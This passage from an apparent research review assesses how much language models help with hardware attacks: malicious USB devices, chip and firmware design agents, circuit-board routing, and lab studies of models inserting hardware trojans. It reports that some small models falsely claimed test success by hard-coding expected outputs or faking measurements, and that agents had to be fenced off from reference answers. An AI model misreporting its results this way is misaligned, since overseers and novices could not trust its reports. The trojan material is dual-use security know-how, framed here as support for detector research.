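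Angel and colleagues tested their own system, Cinch, which keeps USB devices in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and inspects their traffic before it reaches the user's system. Some of the team worked apart from the developers and tried to defeat it in three rounds. In the last round, Cinch stopped 18 of 23 attacks. It stopped 19 after the developers studied the recordings and adjusted its settings.

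Cinch's success rate was therefore at most 83% against colleagues who had the source code. Most of the attacks tried to crash the computer with malformed data, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Cinch would stop a device that behaves like a normal keyboard. To stop such a device, Cinch needs it, or an adapter attached to it, to prove its identity. Cinch also slowed fast USB 3 transfers by 38%.

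Other designs rely on the user to check the device. One asks users what kind of device they expected when they plug it in, so that a supposed storage stick cannot act as a keyboard without their noticing. Griscioli and Pizzonia (2018), in *USBCaptchaIn*, propose a small box for industrial computers that displays a code and accepts a keyboard only after the user has typed the code on it, which is impossible on a storage stick because it has no keys. They built prototypes and collected informal comments from experts, but did not measure accuracy.

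*FirmUSB* (2017) argues that a device's outward behaviour is a poor basis for trust and that defenders should analyse its firmware. The firmware is hard to get because manufacturers often don't release it even in machine-readable form.

The USB industry responded with an authentication scheme for the Type-C connector, in which a device uses a secret key to prove where it came from. Tian and colleagues built a formal model of the 2017 specification and used software to search it for logical flaws. They found that a device with malicious firmware could still pass authentication. The scheme met its goals only when they assumed that something else had already verified the firmware, and BadUSB had exploited the lack of that verification.

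The most detailed recent accuracy figures concern typing rhythm. People hold each key for a slightly different time and pause irregularly between keys, and a machine has to imitate this to pass as human. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, tested whether a detector could distinguish human from machine typing by timing alone, without knowing who was typing or what. They took 18,816 recorded sessions of human typing and made artificial versions with the same text and machine-generated timing. The generators ranged from random numbers to neural networks trained on human typing.

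They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With their best mix of training data, the detector scored above 0.9 for nine of the twelve generators, but 0.89, 0.71 and 0.71 for the other three. More sophisticated imitations of human typing were not consistently harder to detect.

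These laboratory results are encouraging, but Lotto and colleagues never ran the artificial typing through a real USB device, and they did not estimate how often the detector would mistake a person's typing for artificial typing in daily use. False alarms could easily make it unusable. The main results use samples of 70 keystrokes. If an office worker types 14,000 keystrokes a day, or 200 such samples, a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt that worker twice a day. A malicious device might also do some of its damage before it has typed 70 keys.

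Locking the computer is a simpler precaution against the ordinary keyboard attack. As Lotto and colleagues note, a device that types commands does not by itself get past a login screen. The attack fails if the locked computer offers nothing useful before login.

### What a language model could still add

None of these studies compared attackers who had a language model with attackers who did not, so any estimate of uplift has to start from the parts of the attack that were still difficult.

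Before language models arrived, nearly anyone who wanted a working malicious USB device could already get one, so the success rate for obtaining a device was close to its maximum. Even flawless firmware written by a model would mostly duplicate what was already public. A novice might find a chatbot easier to follow than a manual or an online tutorial, which could save some time. An attacker who wanted an unusual custom device would gain more from a model.

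The commands that the device types are software, and public collections of them also existed before language models. A model could be more useful if the target ran uncommon programs or the attacker needed new malware. But the same help would serve someone who sends malware by email, so it counts as uplift for malware in general rather than for hardware specifically.

Language models could more plausibly help attackers persuade their targets. FIN7 had to write convincing letters pretending to be from a government department and a retailer. A model can write such letters in fluent English, or any other major language, and tailor them to a particular firm or employee. The letter probably affects whether someone plugs in a mailed USB stick more than a label affects whether they plug in one they find, so the campus experiment is a weak guide to how much this would help.

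A better disguise can add only a little to the success of dropped drives because their success rate is already high. Suppose that it raised the rate per drive from 45% to 55%, and that finders act independently. If an attacker left five drives, the chance of at least one success would rise from 95% to 98%. The disguise would matter more to an attacker who had only one attempt to reach a particular person.

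Models might also help skilled attackers find flaws in the software that handles USB devices. The Hacker News' *USB2Shell Linux Kernel Flaw Lets Malicious USB Devices Gain Root Access* (December 2026) reported that Drivesec had taken full control of an unpatched Linux system with a specially made USB device, without logging in. A flaw like this is much more useful to an attacker than another keyboard device because a locked screen doesn't protect against it. Automated tools could already find bugs in USB software without language models. Tian and colleagues mention one that found more than 40 in Linux's USB drivers in 2017. Defenders can use the same methods, and a software update can fix the flaw.

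Even with a language model's help, someone has to post the device or carry it to the victim. Each attempt costs money and may leave fingerprints, camera footage or a postal record. By contrast, a model can write a thousand fraudulent emails for almost nothing, and the sender can be in another country. Language models are therefore likely to increase the number of malicious emails far more than the number of malicious USB devices.

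## How well models design chips

An attacker can buy a malicious USB device ready-made, but altering or building a chip takes design skills that few people have. Language models could therefore help attackers more with chips than with USB devices, if the models can do the design work. Researchers have tested that ability mostly on legitimate circuits.

*Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial in which an experienced hardware engineer on the team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to design a small 8-bit processor. Across 125 messages, GPT-4 wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification. The engineer divided up the work, carried information from one conversation to the next and rejected 65 answers. Of those rejections, 57 came in the first eight of 19 topics, so the engineer apparently had to learn how to use the model.

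The engineer also wrote the tests, because many of GPT-4's did not compile. The team sent the processor to be manufactured in a 130nm process and believed it was the first tape-out with HDL written wholly by AI. They tested the design in simulation and on an FPGA, but the paper gives no results from the finished chip. They concluded that GPT-4 was more useful for assisting an engineer than for designing on its own.

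### How benchmarks score a design

A hardware benchmark is a set of design problems that software can grade automatically. The model receives an English description of a circuit, often with some existing code, and returns HDL, which must first compile. A simulator then runs the circuit with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Some benchmarks also run synthesis, because HDL that works in simulation can still describe something that no arrangement of gates can implement.

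Most papers report pass@1, the chance that a single answer passes. Researchers usually collect several answers to each problem and calculate:

pass@1 = average over all problems of (answers that pass ÷ answers given)

A design can pass its tests and still be wrong, since a testbench tries only some of the possible inputs. *GateTruth* (2026) planted small faults in the correct designs of RTLLM, a widely used benchmark, and the benchmark's tests caught only about 56% of them. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 448 designs from its own agent system that had passed the official tests, and found 31 (7%) faulty. The true number may be higher, because only 216 of the 448 could be compared with a correct design.

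VerilogEval, another standard benchmark, is vulnerable to contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the problems and solutions during training and memorized the answers. Its problems come from HDLBits, a public practice website, as *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) notes. The survey by Knechtel and colleagues cites a study that found contamination rates near 100% for benchmarks such as VerilogEval in most commercial models. One of the study's methods checks how easily a model predicts the least predictable words in a text, because success suggests that the text was in its training data.

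This method cannot prove that a model memorised a particular answer, and short textbook circuits are fairly predictable anyway. But VerilogEval's solutions are also short, averaging only 16 lines according to *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The best systems now score above 95% on the benchmark, which is weak evidence that they could design something large or new.

### Scores on harder benchmarks

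*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CVDP, a benchmark of 783 problems selected from 1,313 that about 35 hardware engineers wrote from scratch. The public release omits the solutions to limit contamination. The best model in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 34% on code generation. That figure covers both designing circuits and writing tests for them, and models were much worse at writing tests. Claude scored 53% on debugging but only 6% on writing the code that checks a circuit's outputs.

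ChipBench followed in early 2026 and used longer circuits, some from real processors. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash shared the best single-model score, 31%. MAGE, an agent system that had reached 95% on VerilogEval, scored 37%. Yu and colleagues had to simplify the problems that involved several connected modules, because every model failed when it had to write the whole design.

By November 2026, models had nearly solved both benchmarks. In ChipArc, a model proposes changes to a design, and a separate program tests each change and keeps it only if the results improve. Wang and colleagues mainly used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

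| Benchmark | Date | Model | Method | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, circuit design and debugging | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One attempt | about 43% |
| CVDP, same categories | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | First draft | 60% |
| CVDP, same categories | November 2026 | Kimi K3 in ChipArc | Repeated attempts with test results | 95% |
| ChipBench | February 2026 | Claude 4.5 Opus | One attempt | 31% |
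| ChipBench | November 2026 | Kimi K3 in ChipArc | Repeated attempts with test results | 89% |

The 43% is higher than Claude's headline score because it leaves out the test-writing problems, which the later CVDP run did not include.

The newer model did better on its first draft, but the larger gain came from seeing the test results and trying again. The pattern was the same on ChipBench with an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, which scored at most 29% in a single attempt but solved 78% of the problems when run inside ChipArc. The retries cost about $1 per solved CVDP problem.

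The model had help that is rarely available in real projects. The official tests already contained the right answers, and ChipArc kept feeding the test results back to the model. Someone designing a new circuit has to write the tests as well. Models have become better at writing tests since Chip-Chat, at least with support. In *AgentDV* (2026), Claude could not produce a working test environment for any of nine designs by itself, but with an agent framework, an average of 80.9% of its tests passed. That percentage does not measure how many bugs the tests would catch.

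*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) describes RTL benchmarks as proxies and says it does not claim that agents have solved RTL design. That caution still seems right, even though benchmark scores have risen since.

### Why the design language matters

People who know only software might prefer to describe a circuit in a language they can already read. High-level synthesis lets them do this by translating a restricted form of C into a circuit.

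*From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) compared how well models write chip designs in six languages, using 202 tasks. Knechtel and colleagues report that 83–88% of the Verilog designs passed simulation, but only 3–10% of those in C did. Designs in a Python-based language also did poorly. Training data contains far more Verilog than other design languages, which probably explains part of the gap.

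The C result also depends on how the researchers tested the designs. High-level synthesis adds signals that start a circuit and indicate when it has finished, and the standard testbenches were not designed to handle them. Some designs may therefore have failed because of their connections to the testbench, even though their logic was correct. *FPGA-GEN* (2026) lists several C-based systems that score above 90% on other sets of problems, but it warns that those sets differ too much for the systems to be ranked.

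Models can evidently write good C for circuits when used with suitable tools. But a software developer who simply asks a model for a circuit is more likely to get a working one in Verilog than in C, and they may not be able to check the Verilog. The model therefore helps them write Verilog more than it reduces their need to understand it.

### From a short specification to a layout

Most benchmark problems cover one part of a design, but in March 2026 the company Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had designed a complete processor core (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). The agent worked from a 219-word requirements document for a simple core based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In 12 hours, without human help, it produced several versions, each with a finished layout. The reported version ran at 1.48 GHz, a little below the target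 of 1.6 GHz. It scored roughly the same on a standard speed test as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

The agent first wrote and reviewed a design proposal. It then wrote and tested each module before assembling the processor and running test programs on it. Verkor had supplied Spike, a trusted RISC-V simulator, so the agent could check its processor's behaviour against Spike's. When the two differed, the agent traced the signals to find the cause. In one case, the processor was executing instructions that it should have discarded after a jump. Once the programs ran correctly, the agent used timing reports from the layout software to redesign the slow parts.

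The task was easier than many real design tasks because Spike could provide the correct result for any test program. Designers of a new kind of chip often have to build such a reference themselves.

The layout also used ASAP7, an academic prediction of a 7nm process that no factory runs. The 1.48 GHz figure is therefore an estimate from design software, and Krishna and colleagues do not report a manufactured chip.

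The paper reports that the models sometimes treated Verilog as if it ran line by line, like software. In one case, the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, which does not follow. Such errors showed up in the timing reports, but fixing them took extra work. The agent also needed precise, measurable requirements. Without a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a significantly slower processor.

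Krishna and colleagues therefore think experienced architects will remain critical for guiding such systems. Verkor has customers for its agent and an interest in making it look capable, so this admission deserves some weight.

### Larger and less familiar designs

Some people in the industry objected that the models may have seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Verkor's second paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026), calls the objection "specious" but offers a useful test of it. Verkor had an improved agent build an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory of language models. Google had announced TurboQuant only that March, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it.

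The agent worked for about 80 hours, starting from the TurboQuant paper, existing software and a one-page request. It chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced a layout for a large FPGA with 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. Krishna and colleagues tested the accelerator in simulation, using only short inputs because they had few servers. The agent is unlikely to have copied this design. Copying is more plausible for another of its designs, an encryption core, because many public examples exist.

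The new version still had weaknesses. It could spend 20 minutes checking the code before answering a simple question about the design, and it sometimes proposed complicated circuit changes when a small change to the layout settings would have worked. The main bottleneck was human review. The requests came from people who knew what to specify, including the clock speed and number format, so the results are weak evidence about what a novice could achieve.

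By autumn 2026, agents were improving much more complex processors. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) started with BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. BOOM is an out-of-order design, so it can execute an instruction as soon as its data is ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. In less than a month, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made it 2.34 times as fast. The new version completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle and has a 27% faster clock, but takes up 33% more area.

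The team checked it by running more than 30 trillion instructions on FPGA-based simulators. This is far stronger evidence than passing an ordinary benchmark, although the clock speed is again an estimate by design software. The headline time also leaves out the many months the researchers spent developing the process that the agents followed.

Part of that work was to stop the agents from cheating. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, released in June, that can keep agents away from reference answers and confidential factory data. The BLOOM agents received timing results only for an older 130nm process whose details are public, because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from showing them data on newer ones.

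### Physical design

Physical design turns a network of gates into a layout. Engineers write scripts to control the software that does this, and one wrong option can stop the whole process.

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical-design problems. The best models scored above 80% on basic knowledge, but none reached 50% on scripts for the two main commercial layout programs. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45.5% on one and 42.2% on the other. In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model had chosen the right command but got its options wrong or left some out. The manuals and scripts for commercial tools are often confidential, so models have seen few examples. This may help explain why Verkor's agent, which used open-source tools, could complete its processor layouts.

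*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of help improved the scripts. On one commercial program, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 18.9% by itself and 60.0% with access to manuals and guidebooks. An agent system with instructions written by experienced engineers, including working scripts and advice on fixing common faults, reached 80.0%. That system also divided the work among several agents, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the instructions.

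The difference was larger on complete layouts. With the manuals alone, the model failed in the early stages on most of the ten designs. The full system completed all ten for a commercial 28nm process, but three of the larger designs broke manufacturing rules, one in 125 places. The system also could not run the standard check that a layout matches its intended circuit. These layouts were not ready for a factory, although models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro might do better.

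Much of the skill an attacker needs may therefore be contained in the engineers' instructions. Experts have to write these instructions, but less experienced people can then use them.

### From legitimate to malicious design

An attacker who wants to alter a chip at RTL first has to understand somebody else's design, as King and colleagues did for their login attack. Models have become good at legitimate work of this kind. ChipArc passed 73 of the 75 problems in one CVDP set, where an agent has to find and fix faults or make other changes in a public project without a list of the files to edit. A typical project has 52 files and about 17,000 lines. Agents also improved BOOM, a large processor that other people had designed.

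This is the strongest evidence from ordinary design work that a model could help an attacker. But it applies only to an attacker who already has the code, because the models in the benchmarks and the BOOM project could read the full designs.

An attacker also wants the change to escape notice, which benchmarks do not measure. The 31 faulty designs in the ChipArc study show that accidental mistakes can get through a testbench, but commercial chip teams test much more thoroughly. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that testing accounts for more than half of a design's cost. A trojan would have to get through those tests and any human review. Scores on harmless tasks also do not show whether a model would agree to help with a harmful one.

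The results are also better evidence about experts than about novices, because engineers wrote the CVDP problems, Verkor's requirements and the instructions for OpenLayout. A skilled designer with access to a chip's code could probably save a good deal of time with these systems.

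## How well models handle FPGAs, firmware and circuit boards

Engineers can do most of a chip's design in simulation, but firmware, FPGA designs and circuit boards eventually have to work on a real device. That requires writing the code or drawing the circuit, finding faults from measurements, and handling the physical object. Models have improved most at writing code and less reliably at finding faults, and few experiments have let them handle anything physical.

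### Why code can compile and still fail

Ordinary software often produces an error message when it fails, but firmware can be wrong without producing one. This is because much of firmware's work is writing numbers into a chip's registers, the small stores that control what the chip does, and code that writes a wrong number is still valid.

In one example from *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a program meant to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light every second. One wrong setting left the sensor in visible-light mode, so the program always reported zero ultraviolet. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, and the agent took the reading as a sign that its program worked.

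Timing errors can be just as hard to notice. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes a small radio transmitter whose timer is off by half a percent. Its program compiles and runs, but the receiver rejects its packets, and no single device detects the problem.

The parts themselves add uncertainty, because a chip's datasheet may leave its start-up steps ambiguous and a cheap copy of the chip may not behave as the datasheet describes. A model that receives only text also cannot see a loose wire. In a case from *WIP* (2026), a chatbot helping a student debug a circuit first treated the problem as a software fault, and suggested other causes only after the programming connection turned out to be invalid.

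### Writing firmware

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbedBench, a set of 126 small tasks that first appeared in June 2025. One task is to make a counter that goes up by three with each button press. The tasks use nine kinds of component, such as lights, buttons and displays, on three platforms. The team tested ten models in a simulator, not on physical boards.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 55.6% of the tasks when it received the circuit diagram and 50.0% when it also had to design the circuit. Models did worse when they had to translate programs from Arduino, a platform popular with beginners, to ESP-IDF, the manufacturer's toolkit for a common wireless chip. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed only 29.4%. About 42% of the ESP-IDF programs that the team examined contained syntax errors.

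Models also made mistakes in handling the physical parts. The contacts in a button bounce when someone presses it, so a chip can register one press as several. When models had the circuit diagram, poor handling of this bounce caused about 40% of their errors in the button tasks.

By November 2026 the results were far better. Zhao and colleagues built EmbedGym, a simulator that runs the same compiled file an engineer would load onto a real board and connects it to virtual sensors, circuits and wireless networks. They gave eight models 598 tasks across six combinations of chip and programming toolkit. Hidden tests changed the sensor readings, pressed buttons and checked the device's response at set times. Each model attempted every task with three levels of feedback.

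| Feedback available to the agent | Tasks passed, all models |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the running program's printed output | 80.8% |
| All of these, plus control of the inputs and a view of each part's state | 89.1% |

With compiler messages alone, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but about a fifth of those then failed. Printed output barely helped because an undisturbed sensor keeps giving normal readings. Agents given this output fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke 6.1% that had previously passed.

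The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of tasks with full access, at an average cost of about three cents each. On ESP-IDF, where the 2025 record was 29.4%, the best model passed 92% with compiler messages alone, and two models reached 99% with full access. Not all of this gain comes from better models, because the 2025 tasks were different and the 2025 models had only one attempt, so they couldn't correct syntax errors. The gain is still the largest in any of the three abilities.

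To check the simulator's accuracy, Zhao and colleagues ran 60 of the agents' programs on physical boards. Half of the programs had passed in simulation and half had failed. The physical and simulated results matched in 59 cases. The remaining program failed in simulation because it did not read a compass chip the way its datasheet required, but it worked on the physical board, which had a copy of the chip that tolerated the error.

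An older result looks nearly as good as these but is probably too high. *EmbedGenius* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that its system completed 86.5% of more than 350 tasks on physical boards. According to Zhao and colleagues, the system, later published as AutoEmbed, judges success by messages that the model's own program prints. When they applied that check to their own tasks, 25–38% of the programs it accepted failed the hardware tests.

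For simple firmware, a person may not need a model from a leading company. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five control tasks, such as keeping the water level in a tank within limits, with both the chip and the tank simulated. When the models had to check their own work, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs. Qwen3.5-27B, running on a single graphics card, passed nine, and the smallest model passed none. Fifteen runs are too few to rank the models precisely, but the Qwen result matters for misuse because no company can monitor or refuse requests to a model on the user's own computer.

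In EmbedGym, the agents received a specification and a table of every connection between the chip and the other parts. Someone who wants to change the firmware in a finished product usually has neither, and often lacks the original code. The scores are therefore better evidence that a model can help build a new device than that it can help tamper with an existing one.

### Finding a fault from measurements

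Agents often have the evidence they need and still miss the fault. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 EmbedGym tasks that agents failed despite full access to the simulator. In nearly all of them, the agents had tested the device. In 43% of the failures, the bug was visible in the simulator's output, but the agent overlooked it. In another 35%, the agent tried only normal inputs and never tested the case that failed.

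LoopHIL tested similar skills on real radio equipment. Shah and colleagues chose six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from small ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model attempted four tasks in two ways, once as an ordinary coding agent with the equipment attached and once through LoopHIL, which provides ready-made device commands, summaries of instrument measurements, expert notes, and automatic checks that suggest which device is at fault.

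| Task | Ordinary coding agent | With LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a steady signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send and decode packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets from a low-power tag that reflects another device's signal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Get a commercial receiver to accept the tag's packets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to having hardware in the loop, but the ordinary agents had the same hardware. LoopHIL added structured access to it, the experts' notes and the checks, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. On the three easier tasks, the difference was at most one run. The large gain came on the hardest task, where agents using LoopHIL's tools did not have to configure the commercial receiver from scratch.

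The team checked the agents' reports independently by decoding the recorded signals with separate software, confirming that the radio had recorded them, and comparing the agents' logs with the receiver's output. This exposed seven false claims of success by ordinary agents and four by agents using LoopHIL. All of them came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In some cases the model had written the expected answer into its program or generated the "measurement" in software. A novice who cannot check such a claim could easily believe it.

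When Shah and colleagues added a logic analyser, which records the electrical signals on a chip's pins, the number of runs that completed the third task rose from four to five with LoopHIL and fell from three to two without LoopHIL. These changes are too small to mean much. A more informative result is that only two of the ordinary agents used the analyser. One agent saw that the tag's processor was not running but blamed the wiring.

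In another variation, agents also had to reduce the tag's power consumption after completing the hardest task. Completion with LoopHIL fell from five of six runs to one. The extra work used up time, and changes that save power can disrupt the tag's timing. The commercial receiver required more precise timing than LoopHIL's checks did, so a change could pass those checks and still stop the receiver from accepting packets.

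### Building a processor with an FPGA in the loop

Agents have also designed processors and tested them on FPGA boards. In an early example, *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) used an agent to design two simple processors and ran one on an FPGA board. The agent proposed corrections, but an engineer had to approve them. It handled individual modules well but was poor at making them fit together. For example, modules sometimes used different codes for the same instruction. The engineer also had to create a missing program file and fix mismatched connections before the design would work on the board.

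By October 2026, the human was doing much less of the detailed work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) began with a very simple processor and ended with one that can start up to three instructions at once and execute them out of order. The human set the goals for each stage, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote and tested the RTL, ran it on the board and analysed the results.

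The surviving records for three of the later improvements contain 11 messages from the human. Over the same period, the agents ran 115 simulations, built 40 FPGA versions and made four runs on the board. Itoh and Kadomoto warn that these records are incomplete, and a short message from a processor specialist can contain a lot of expertise.

On CoreMark, a standard speed test, the final processor was about 21 times as fast as the first. It scored 12% more per megahertz than NaxRiscv, a well-known open-source design. NaxRiscv still has a slightly higher total score because its published clock speed is higher, though on a faster grade of FPGA. It also uses less than half as much logic.

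The board was particularly useful for finding a fault that short tests had missed. One change made the processor faster in a ten-round test but needed 10% more clock cycles over 8,000 rounds. An agent rejected the change after two runs on the board, more than three hours before the full simulation gave the same result. Other agents then examined the processor round by round and found that it became permanently slower at round 238. They traced this to a stuck predictor that was making the processor wait unnecessarily for memory, and fixed it.

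Agents can find a difficult fault when they have precise measurements and the complete design. In this case, they could also reproduce the fault in simulation and inspect any signal. Someone debugging a physical board can usually measure only a few points, and the cause may be outside the code.

### Designing circuit boards

A board designer first draws a schematic, which shows which pins connect to which. The designer then places the parts on the board and does the routing, which means drawing the copper tracks between them. Models are much better at routing than at schematics in the published tests, but the routing and schematic results come from different models.

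*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested six models on 300 real board designs. The models had to produce the schematics from scratch, using the requirements and datasheets for each board. On average, they passed 72% of the checks on individual connections and 59% of the simulation tests. But the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only 8.15% of the complete designs right.

Small errors add up quickly on a circuit board. If a board needed ten independent things to be right and a model got each right 78% of the time, only about 8% of its boards would work. Models did well with pins that had self-explanatory names, such as those for USB, but often made mistakes with multipurpose pins and with chips that need several separate ground connections.

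The models may be more capable than the 8% suggests. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can have more than one correct design, and fixed rules may reject a valid one. Stronger models have also appeared since the test in March 2026. Even so, someone who asked one of the tested models for a complete board design would probably have received one that did not work.

Routing has improved quickly. *PCBWorld* (2026), a benchmark released in July, found that large boards were an unsolved problem for agents. In November, *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a new system on that benchmark. Simple rules set the initial order and approximate path of the connections, and ordinary routing software draws the tracks. When a connection keeps failing, a language model revises the plan. A board passes only if every connection is complete and none breaks a design rule.

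| Boards | Freerouting, a conventional program | Earlier agent with GPT-5.4 | PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 synthetic | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 99 small, real | 75% | 42% | 95% |
| 10 medium, real | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 large, real | 30% | Not tested | 40% |

The language model improved the results considerably. Without it, the rest of the system passed 54% of the small boards and none of the medium or large ones. With the model, the system completed an average of 95% of the connections on the large boards, but a single missing connection can make a board useless. The results for medium and large boards are rough because each group had only ten boards.

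A board that passes may still have electrical problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the system sometimes ignored the requirements of paired tracks, which carry a signal together and need matching routes. The system also started with a finished schematic and every part in place, so these scores don't measure the work that most models failed at in HWE-Bench.

These skills matter most to an attacker who wants a device that nobody sells, and the schematic may still be a serious bottleneck for that attacker.

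### Handling the physical object

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) reports that an agent designed, built and tested a circuit board. The agent used Claude Opus 5.5 and controlled a robot arm, a circuit printer, a component-placing machine and test instruments. A person asked only for a notch filter, a circuit that blocks a narrow range of frequencies. The agent chose to remove the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity, and the person approved its plan. The run then took 2 hours and 39 minutes. Nobody touched the equipment, although a person stood by the emergency stop.

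The agent first rehearsed the whole job in a simulation of the workbench and found five mistakes, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board. The finished board reduced the hum by 50.6 decibels, exceeding the agent's target of 40, but it also weakened other low frequencies. The agent traced this to the filter's interaction with the equipment connected to its output, and designed an improved version, which it rehearsed but did not build.

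This is an impressive demonstration, but it covers a single run with a very simple circuit of four resistors and four capacitors, and it gives no success rate. Zhou and colleagues also had a bench full of specialised machines, with fixtures to hold the board and blank boards ready to use. Few attackers would have such a bench, and someone who did could probably build a simple board by hand.

For small circuits, a person can do the physical work quickly if a model provides good instructions. In EmbedGym, software produced a wiring sheet for each task, and a person connected the parts, loaded the program and checked that it worked. This took an average of 2.6 minutes, though the parts were easy to connect and the program had already passed its tests in simulation.

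## Laboratory studies in which models insert hardware trojans

Several research teams have asked language models to insert trojans into circuit designs that the researchers supplied. The teams tested the results in simulation or on FPGAs, and none had a chip manufactured.

Researchers who use models to insert trojans usually do so to improve defenses. No trojan has been confirmed in a mass-produced chip, so they develop detectors on artificial examples, mostly hand-written ones from Trust-Hub. *SENTAUR* (Bhandari, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that found only three of 83 Trust-Hub test cases effective. In one faulty case, the trojan activated as soon as the circuit started up instead of waiting for its trigger. If models could write many varied trojans quickly, developers would have better material for training and testing detectors.

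### Studies from 2024

Bhandari and colleagues used GPT-4 to add 14 trojans to a memory block and to write versions of three Trust-Hub trojans for an encryption core. People specified what should trigger each trojan and what harm it should do. The team tested GPT-4's designs on an FPGA and compared them with versions containing hand-written trojans. The amounts of logic used were within about 5% of each other, though some of GPT-4's designs needed 17% more storage elements. These figures cover the whole circuit, so a large difference between two small trojans could look minor. The paper does not report how many attempts failed, so it provides no success rate.

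In *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design*, Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to attack a much larger target, the open-source RISC-V processor CVA6. It can run Linux and has 28,559 lines of code in 96 files. The models could not read all of that code at once, so the team first asked which part of the processor handled the function they wanted to attack, then supplied the code for that part.

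The finished trojan let an ordinary program change memory reserved for the operating system. It worked on an FPGA board running Linux and used 30 of the board's logic elements, compared with about 72,600 for the processor. The three conversations that produced it took 12 prompts and 11 repetitions. The team also collected the models' suggestions for other attacks but describes a complete build of only this one.

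The main difficulty in King and colleagues' 2008 attack was understanding the processor, and a model that can direct an attacker to the right file removes some of that work. However, this study used CVA6, a public design, and computer architecture textbooks explain which part of a processor protects memory. A company's private design, with its own structure and names, would be a harder test.

Kokolakis and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew how to design, simulate and verify chips. The researchers chose the attack themselves and checked the results. They had no comparison group working without a model, so the study cannot show how much time the models saved.

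### The 100% evasion claim

*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely cited result. GHOST is a tool that sends a language model a circuit and a set of expert-written instructions, and receives a version of the circuit with a trojan. The team tried three kinds of trojan on each of three circuits with each of three models, for 27 attempts. A trojan counted as successful only if it passed four checks in turn.

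| Check passed | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design compiled | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| The circuit still did its normal job | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| The trojan worked when triggered | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| The trojan still worked after synthesis | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The abstract reports GPT-4's success rate of 89%, but the three models together succeeded in 14 of 27 attempts, or 52%. GPT-4's result is still impressive given that it took a second or two per attempt, and it failed rarely enough that an attacker could simply try again. Identifying the failed attempts took more skill, because the researchers had to write a separate test by hand to activate each trojan.

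A machine-learning detector called HW2VEC examined nine of the 14 synthesisable trojans and missed them all. It did not finish examining the other five, all in the encryption core, within the four hours that the team allowed. The abstract states that every synthesisable trojan escaped the detector, but the journal version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), limits the claim to trojans that the detector finished examining.

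Missing nine trojans out of nine is a bad result for HW2VEC, but it does not show that the trojans were unusually well hidden. According to the journal version, HW2VEC's training data included no memory controllers or serial ports, the two kinds of circuit it managed to examine. It might therefore have missed hand-written trojans in those circuits too.

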